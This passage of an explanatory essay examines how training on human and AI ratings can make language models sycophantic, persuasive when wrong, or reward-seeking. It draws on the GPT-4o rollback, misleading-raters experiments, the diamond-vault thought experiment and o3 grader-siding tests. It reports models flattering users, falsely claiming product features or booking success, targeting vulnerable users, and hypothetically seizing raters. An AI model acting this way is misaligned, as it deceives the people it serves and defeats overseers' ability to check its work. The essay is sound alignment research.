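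In one of these experiments, 800 people chatted about a real conflict of their own, so they were rating advice about themselves, as chatbot users do. Each person rated either affirming or disapproving answers, and there was no neutral version. The experiments show that affirmation earns higher ratings than disapproval, but they don't show how it would compare with a tactful answer that explained the other person's side.

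Existing training data show a weaker preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. In most pairs where the answers differed in this respect, people chose the more agreeable one:

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Implied score gap |
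|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

The last column is the log of the ratio of wins to losses, which is the gap a Bradley–Terry model would learn if the answers differed in no other way. Even the smallest gap matches the one in the earlier example, where pressure 10 doubled the share of flattery. In practice, more agreeable answers may also be better in other ways, and much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

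The clearest test is what people chose when the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery, and that the effect depends on who the raters are and what instructions they get. They add that raters can teach a model sycophancy without making mistakes. If users in the data are usually right, raters will correctly reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users in general.

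### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably sycophantic. In one exchange Lambert describes, a user told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model encouraged the idea.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's mistake. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores flattery half a point lower and user feedback scores it one point higher. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total reward and user feedback 20%, flattery scores 0.2 points lower overall. If the split is 60% and 40%, flattery scores 0.1 points higher,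 and training starts to increase it.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it. Those users were giving the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so their reaction was a poor check on that reward. The release finished on 25 April, and the rollback began three days later. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of user ratings.

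### Measured sycophancy in late 2026

In recent results, sycophancy differs greatly between models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how far a user's fairly confident opinion shifts the judgements of eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 did not shift at all, while Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 percentage points even on cases it otherwise judged consistently. Across ten of the models, the shift was about 40 points larger on cases where a model's own answers were almost evenly split than on those it judged consistently. A benchmark of mostly clear cases will therefore understate sycophancy on difficult ones.

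Wording and context can also affect sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes earlier work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users put their view as a question instead of an assertion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

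These differences make it hard to say how much sycophancy comes from human comparisons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its three benchmarks gave nine measurements of the change during preference-based training. Sycophancy rose in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points, and stayed the same or fell in the other five. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points. Most of the final level of sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage in which models imitate example answers.

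In one of the nine cases, the model already sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time before preference-based training, so that rate had little room to rise. This can't explain the cases in which sycophancy fell. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the example answers came from stronger models that had already gone through preference-based training. Human ratings may therefore have contributed indirectly. The study is good evidence against blaming the comparison stage alone, but it covers only small models.

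AI judges can introduce the same pressure without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with rubrics that played these values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect.

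### Over-optimisation

Optimisation also enlarges errors that are in the reward model but not in the ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its score the gold score and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

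With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers the score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

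Random noise alone would not produce this fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Some answers then score highly only because their noise is high, so picking high-scoring answers raises the gold score by half as much as the reward model's score, on average. A falling gold score means that the errors follow some other pattern. For example, they may be largest on outputs unlike those in the training data.

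Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. But the gold model was the standard in this experiment, so its ratings could not be biased. With human raters in its place, the gold curve would show their ratings, and quality by the intended standard could start to fall while those ratings were still rising.

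Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Lambert describes a test in which researchers split a dataset of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This method exposes errors that the two models don't share. If raters in both halves favoured flattery, both models would reward it, and their scores would keep rising together.

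### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees that regret, the value lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one, is low even in the worst case. However, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

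A reward model with a small average error can still lead a policy to give mostly worthless answers. Suppose the reward model correctly scores 99.9% of the starting model's answers but scores the remaining 0.1%, which are worthless, ten points too high. Its average error is only 0.01 points. If the correctly scored answers all get 0 and the worthless ones get 10, optimisation at pressure 1 multiplies the odds of a worthless answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. Worthless answers then make up 96% of the policy's answers.

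If the average error is 0.01 points, an answer with a ten-point error can make up at most 0.1% of the test data. A low enough average therefore limits the error on every answer in the data, but the rarer an answer is, the lower the average must be. A language model can write so many different texts that almost all of them are extremely rare.

### What the usual remedies fix

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move, but not in which direction. In the opening example, keeping flattery below 25% requires a pressure of no more than 0.29. A real one-point improvement in accuracy would then raise an answer's odds by only a third. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. Lambert reports that a stronger penalty can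 reduce over-optimisation for the same distance moved.

A reward-model ensemble is a group of reward models whose disagreement is a sign that a score may be wrong. Developers might train five models from different starting points or on different samples of the comparisons, then use the lowest of the five scores. If one model gives a strange answer 10 points and another gives it −1, the answer scores no higher than −1. This helps with errors caused by chance or too little data. But if raters favour flattery, all five models will learn to score flattering answers about a point higher, and the lowest score will rise by about a point too.

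Christiano and colleagues kept collecting ratings during training. Fresh ratings help when a policy starts to produce outputs that the original raters never saw, but if 73% of raters prefer flattery, new comparisons will confirm the one-point gap.

Fresh ratings can even add to the growth if developers start each round from the newly trained policy and measure the KL penalty from that policy. The first round at pressure 1 raises flattery from 20% to 40%. A second round at the same pressure multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7 again, raising it to 65%, the same level as a single round at pressure 2.

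## When training makes errors harder for raters to see

Training on ratings can make a policy's mistakes harder to catch, even if the raters have no bias and are only sometimes fooled. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and reject wrong answers only when they spot the fault. Half of the starting model's answers are correct, 30% are wrong in ways raters notice, and 20% are wrong in ways they miss. If the reward model scores approved answers one point above rejected ones, increasing the optimisation pressure changes the mix as follows.

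| Pressure | Correct | Wrong, fault missed | Wrong, fault noticed | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 25% | 14% | 64% |
| 2 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 83% |
| 4 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |

This model has improved, and 71% of its answers are now correct. But raters who used to catch most of its mistakes now catch almost none. The raters have not changed, but training removed the errors they could see and made the others more common, which is a selection effect.

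The table shows a mild case, because correct answers and hidden errors get the same score and so keep the same ratio. If raters prefer a smooth wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, the ratio shifts towards errors. If a policy cannot work out the right answer, it can only gain approval by making its guesses more convincing, so approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

### Testing raters before and after training

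Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern with human raters. Besides the programming task, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Thirty-five raters hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. Ten students judged the programs. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

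The policies had 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate human-written arguments or programs. For the questions, the researchers trained two reward models, one on human verdicts on answers to such questions and one on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
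|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of errors can't explain the rise. Raters did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained with the task-specific reward.

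The other two columns show which outputs received the extra approval. Raters make an error when they approve a wrong output or reject a right one, so if correctness is constant, wrong outputs account for half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. For programming, that is about 14.3 points, so essentially all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approval of right answers fell by 4.8.

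Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The share was 71% and 76% in the two question set-ups and 90% among the programming raters, although the last figure comes from only ten people (p = 0.049). The students who rated programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying.

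The outputs had changed in ways that made the raters' usual checks fail. Wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs had a more tangled structure and fewer of the obvious slips that students looked for first, so the students had to rely mostly on their own simple tests. In many of the new false approvals in programming, raters were only 75% confident that the program was correct.

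### How fair the comparison was

The starting models made errors that raters could easily spot, such as arguments that began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Any training that made the writing more coherent would have hidden such errors, so part of the measured effect is probably due to how incoherent the starting models were. A current assistant already writes coherently before this kind of training, so its raters' accuracy may fall less.

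The time limits also matter, because a typical QuALITY passage is about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people could read in three minutes. Raters used the full time for both models. Wen and colleagues did not test whether longer limits or raters with more expertise would reduce the effect.

The researchers also ran a control that rewarded the policy only for being correct. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, and raters' false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. The programming raters also became better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the errors harder to catch. The control is weaker evidence for the question task, because the reward there ignored the policy's arguments. Those arguments stayed unconvincing, and raters often answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as withholding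 approval.

The programming experiment used a hand-made rule as its reward, so it shows only what happens when the training signal and the raters miss the same faults. It doesn't show how often a reward model trained on raters' real verdicts about programs would miss those faults.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the study. They found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could judge how an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The policy was given only the opening of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. In the reruns, trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time,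 whatever the question. The original finding that correctness did not improve is therefore unsurprising, since the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the general reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, revised the prompts and had the policy go through its reasoning before answering. With these changes, the reward still rose, and accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%.

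They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but one of their checks contradicts this. When they withheld the text again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall during training as it had originally, so the change of model or prompts must explain some of the difference. Accuracy can also rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the opening table, but they had no human raters, so they couldn't test whether this happened.

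Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters cannot check a long text for every answer. They added that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information to rely on, and that the paper by Wen and colleagues never mentions the shortened passages. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily assume the passage was left out for brevity.

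The critics are more convincing on the question task. The paper presents its set-up as standard, but few developers would knowingly train a policy on questions it cannot answer. The result is still informative about graders that have no means of checking answers, as happens in some tasks. The programming result is better supported because the reward came from running the programs. However, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited outputs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that policy.

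### Shoppers who learned the outcome later

A later human study avoids the missing-text problem because its chatbot had access to all the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop for a product with a required feature, such as a particular screen resolution. The shoppers could not see the features and had to ask the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

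Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. The others used one trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase had shown the outcome. A language model gave both sets of ratings. Buying an unsuitable product counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

| Timing of training ratings | Shoppers' first rating (of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average value | Buyers who regretted it |
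|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots are almost identical. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, and might have picked the other, which left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation between a shopper's first rating and the value of the purchase.

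No group of shoppers used the chatbot before either kind of training, so the study compares two ways of training and does not measure a decline in people's judgement. The shoppers also chose from fixed questions and got prepared replies. But the study shows real people giving good ratings to advice they rejected once they knew the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training for immediate satisfaction changed the chatbot's claims about products that had the feature, products that lacked it and products for which the information was missing. After training, the chatbot claimed that the feature was present in 97.8% of products that had it, up from 87.5%. It made the same claim for 67.9% of products that lacked the feature, up from 11.8%, and for 84.5% of those with missing information, up from 20.9%. The chatbot's own estimates of the facts changed less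 than its claims.

A careful shopper could not do much better, because training had made the chatbot's positive claims nearly useless as evidence. If the three cases are equally common, these figures imply that the chatbot's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards, only slightly more than the third of all products that have the feature. Shoppers had no other source, so the training had removed most of the information they needed to judge the service.

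### Rewards from users

Paid raters usually judge a stranger's conversation, so the policy has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Users who rate their own conversations have already revealed a good deal about themselves, which the policy could use to exploit their particular weaknesses.

Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest. A policy that can't tell users apart would average −0.96 by encouraging such plans, so training would stop it. But if earlier messages show which users will approve, the policy can encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice. The size of the minority then hardly matters, because the reward for each conversation depends only on the user in it.

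Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that these users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, including therapy-like talks and travel bookings. When only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with the rest, even if the background text did not describe those users as gullible. Training on user feedback also increased harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

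An overall average would hide this behaviour. The model trained with a user group that was 2% vulnerable also scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, where users could not see that the tool had failed, the model trained without this filter had learned to report success, a case of deceptive inflation. Filtering stopped the false reports, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Training thus selected for behaviour that got past the filter as well as the users.

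The main weakness of this work is that language models played all the users, and their instructions determined what they would reward. The researchers call one setting unrealistic because users in it always had a good experience after a harmful choice. The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and target a vulnerable minority if one exists and the model can recognize its members, but they don't show how large that minority is among real users or how consistently its members would reward bad advice.

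### From small models to deployed assistants

Evidence from deployed assistants is less direct. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on the heart reactions that people leave on its assistant's messages. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

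When the reward put too much weight on heart reactions, the model also began adding needless affectionate goodbyes. This is easy to notice after reading a few replies, so developers can correct it by changing the reward. Wen and colleagues warn that such spot checks may fail for the errors they studied, because developers who read an output quickly have the same limits as raters. Meta's test measured reactions and model-based scores, so it can't show whether users also became worse at spotting false or harmful replies.

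*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in real conversations. Interactions flagged for a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training on these ratings could therefore reward such interactions, but a correlation in existing conversations does not show what training would do.

The two studies here that compared people's judgments with the truth both used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the assistants of late 2026. Greater ability could weaken or strengthen the effect. A stronger model gets more answers right, so there are fewer errors for raters to miss, and the rerun of the question task suggests that being correct may be easier than being persuasive for a policy with enough information. But people increasingly use strong models for work that a rater can't check in ten minutes,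 and raters will miss a larger share of the errors in that work.

The selection effect depends on how much of the intended standard the reward covers, not only on size. When a full set of tests exists, as in Wen and colleagues' control, training can reward correctness directly. Without one, developers could measure the effect by having raters judge outputs from before and after training under their usual time limits, and having experts check the same outputs without a limit.

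## Which target the trained system pursues

Training on ratings makes approved outputs more common, but it doesn't settle what the system learns to aim for. A programming assistant might aim to write programs that work, or programs that the people checking them will approve. When those people judge correctly, both aims lead to the same programs and earn the same reward. The two aims can lead to different programs when the assistant gets a task that its users can't check.

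Ratings alone can't favour the intended standard over approval. Suppose raters judge 1,000 programs and make predictable mistakes about 20 of them. A system that predicts approval will match all 1,000 verdicts, while a system that predicts correctness will match only 980, so the ratings favour the system that predicts approval. If developers find and remove the mistakes, both systems will match all 980 remaining verdicts, and something other than the ratings will have to determine which one training produces.

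### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this tie in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and a lot of machinery that people don't know how to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast footage people would rate highly. Some of these actions stop a thief, while others let the thief leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

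To forecast the footage correctly after tampering, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues describe this as knowledge that the predictor has and people lack, and ask how developers could train a system to report it. A natural first attempt is to add a "reporter" that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard cases.

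Two different reporters could pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's account of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator looks only at the actions and the forecast footage and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

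| What happened | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | No | No | No |
| It is safe, but glare hides it | No | Yes | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters would give different answers in cases with glare or faked footage, but people label those cases wrongly, so training on their labels would reward the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they think it is worrying enough that the reporters can fit correct labels equally well. Even if people label every training case correctly, it isn't clear which reporter gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, would find.

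One proposed strategy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer checks for three others and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

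A more thorough simulator defeats this strategy. It uses human concepts but checks for all one hundred weaknesses, so it recognises the operator's trick without translating what the predictor has learned. In training, it is wrong only if the predictor misses the trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too. Later, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the thorough simulator would not, because none of the human concepts it uses would reveal it.

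Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy from its contest that compares two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers that differ aren't necessarily true, and a reporter could earn the reward by basing its answers on any hidden detail that distinguishes the two worlds.

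Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. To build these cases, they assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, although they expect a real AI to be messier. Their counterexamples therefore show that these strategies don't guarantee an honest reporter, but can't be used to estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one.

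### When a small error is harmless

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives rater error as one reason. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn those errors. The best prediction of what people will say includes their mistakes, and this is true for any system. He adds that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them.

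The earlier example of raters who favour long answers supports the point about prediction. The point about killing people needs more argument, and a 2023 forum dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, examines it. The questioner asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, rather than just losing some value where it is wrong. The respondent agrees that a slight error is harmless, as long as it is slight everywhere.

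A short calculation supports this. Suppose a reward model's score r never differs from the true value G by more than ε. If a system picks the output with the highest score, then

G(picked) ≥ r(picked) − ε ≥ r(best) − ε ≥ G(best) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the picked output scores at least as high as the output with the highest true value. If no score is off by more than 0.1, the picked output's true value is at most 0.2 below the highest, however many outputs the system searches. The guarantee fails if the system can find even one output that the reward model greatly overrates. The respondent expects many such outputs, because in some situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. Large errors are less dangerous where the true value and the score are both very low, since the system picks outputs with high scores.

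A large error in a measure can do damage on familiar outputs as well as in new situations. At 20, the questioner tried to read more pages per day and drifted towards lighter, faster books. The questioner offers this as a counterexample to the guarantee, since the measure was imperfect but the books were of a familiar kind. The guarantee never applied, however, because counting pages greatly overrates light books.

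Strong optimisation can still increase true value. One commenter on the dialogue describes theorems for a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, selecting ever more strongly for a high score keeps raising the true value. Another commenter objects that value and error are often not independent, and the first accepts that independence is an extremely strong assumption. It fails, for instance, if the outputs that best exploit the rater's blind spots are also worse.

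### Having a concept and pursuing it

Yudkowsky's claim describes what would happen if a system maximised ratings, but it doesn't establish that training produces such a system. The respondent in the dialogue therefore distinguishes having a concept from pursuing it. A system may have a good concept of human happiness and use it to predict how people will behave without choosing actions to make them happy, just as a dishonest salesman may understand exactly what a customer needs without trying to provide it.

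The respondent expects a capable AI to acquire roughly human concepts even from unlabelled data, because they are useful for understanding the world. (The respondent says Yudkowsky doubts even this.) But the respondent expects training on ratings to make the system pursue its concept of the rating process, because a system that pursues ratings gets higher ratings whenever what is rated highly during training differs from what makes humans happy.

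After training, "the rating process" could refer to several targets. A system might pursue what a person would approve after seeing a few snapshots of the world, and arrange only what the snapshots show. It might pursue physical button presses, and lock the raters into suits that press "thumbs up". It might pursue the stored ratings, and fill the database itself. These targets all fit the same training record because no system seized the raters or the database while the developers were collecting the ratings.

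The questioner objects that developers would surely penalise an attempt to seize the raters. They could give the system a chance to do so in a simulation and rate it very badly if it tried. The respondent answers that a system with a detailed model of its training would understand that the real raters were outside the simulation. It would leave the simulated raters alone because the real ones would disapprove, and training would reinforce that reasoning. If the system had access to the real raters, the same reasoning would lead it to seize them. This argument requires the system to understand its training very well, but not to plan beyond a single task.

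Even raters who knew everything would not remove the ambiguity. Their ratings would always match the intended standard during training, so high ratings and happy people would fit the training data equally well as targets, as in the vault case. The respondent points out that a system could learn either target, and that its later behaviour could depend on which one it learned.

### Why the plain meaning might win

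The questioner's best counterargument is that a system may learn the plain meaning of the examples before it has a clear model of its raters. Early in training, it learns that stabbing and shooting people are very bad, and it may generalise to a rule against harming people's bodies. That rule is probably easier to find than a theory of how a group of raters assigns scores. If the system already acts on the rule when it becomes able to model its raters, the rule may survive.

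The rule the system learns has to be general enough to cover new cases. A system that avoids stabbing people only with the types of knife in its training data would be dangerous. But if the system generalises to "whatever produces these ratings", the protection disappears. The plain meaning lies between these extremes, and the questioner admits that it's odd for safety to depend on a system that generalises well but not too well.

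An early lead for the plain meaning lasts longer when raters make fewer errors. Suppose a system acts on the plain meaning 99% of the time and on a model of its raters 1% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the second approach by exp(Δ), where Δ is its advantage in average reward. If rater errors give it an extra point in 2% of cases, Δ is 0.02, and the two approaches become equally common after about 230 rounds. If errors give it an extra point in 20% of cases, this takes about 23 rounds. With no such errors, the system continues to act on the plain meaning 99% of the time. Ending training sooner also helps preserve the lead.

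The respondent thinks that a highly capable AI would rely less on such early habits than people do and more on explicit models and planning. If the AI becomes very capable during training, there may be plenty of time for planning to replace its habits. If the jump in capability comes after training, for instance because of a better way to prompt it, more of the habits may remain. The questioner at first doubts that general ability requires this kind of planning, and suspects that GPT-4 was closer to a collection of overlapping habits. The questioner then tentatively accepts that any truly general AI will do some planning, but is unsure how many simpler habits would remain alongside it.

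Pretrained language models may have a further advantage, because they have learned from human writing what people usually mean by words such as "honest" before anyone rates their outputs. If the ratings are nearly right, using a concept the model already has may be the simplest way to fit them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility and cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first.

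A simpler rule can be favored despite a few predictable errors, but not despite many. In the example of 1,000 programs, a system that aims for correctness can at best treat the 20 mistakes as random. By the usual measure in information theory, recording which verdicts were mistaken then takes about 141 bits. A system that predicts the raters exactly doesn't need this record, so correctness is the shorter overall explanation only if its rule is more than about 141 bits simpler. For a million programs with the same error rate, the rule must be more than about 141,000 bits simpler. If the mistakes are random, neither system can predict them, and the simpler rule gives the shorter explanation however many ratings there are. Gradient descent doesn't count bits, but the calculation shows why more data can help a model ignore random errors and also push it to learn systematic ones.

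### Students that correct their teachers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model could improve on poor supervision by training it on labels from a weaker model, which stood in for the human rater. The strong model corrected some of the weaker model's errors without seeing the right answers, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Harris and colleagues report that the strong model was better at recovering the right answers if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. This fits the idea that a model can correct its supervisor's errors when the relevant concept is already prominent in what the model has learned.

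The student did not correct every error. Harris and colleagues argue that systematic errors are the ones likely to remain, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" explains many ratings at once. Their experiments test a method that describes the evaluator to the model during training, but each also has a control group trained on the flawed signal without useful descriptions.

In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to imitate political articles, each slanted to the left or the right. An AI judge found the model even-handed in 82.0% of tests before this training, but in only 49.8% afterward in the control group. The model had been able to write evenly, but it copied the slant. Because it learned by imitating a capable model's text, the result shows only that a model's existing ability doesn't prevent it from learning a consistent fault.

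In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward partly favoured agreement. The model's rate of wrongly agreeing was 47.4% before training and 47.9% in the control group afterwards. But rejecting a wrong sum earned one point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. If the amounts were evenly spread, both responses earned the same on average, so the reward didn't favour rejecting wrong sums. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model learned an error from its training signal.

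None of these experiments used human raters. A weak model's mistakes may differ from people's, and may be easier or harder for a student model to learn. Human errors could be especially easy for a language model to predict, since people have written so much about what persuades and flatters them.

### Models that side with their grader

By 2026, researchers could look for the target that a large model had learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is an automated process that scores the model's outputs.

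In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 noted the conflict in its reasoning and answered 4. The researchers chose this example by hand. Models also don't always write down such reasoning. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions took the action aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned graders in only 30–32%.

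Telling a model what its grader likes is an unreliable test, because the model may recognise it as one. GPT-5.5 did so when it saw a conflict between a grader and a user, and sided with the user. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, written as though certain facts were true. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the opposite. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team defines the

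grader gap = rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − rate if the other party does

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The comparison is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, or might use comprehensions only because the documents made them more prominent.

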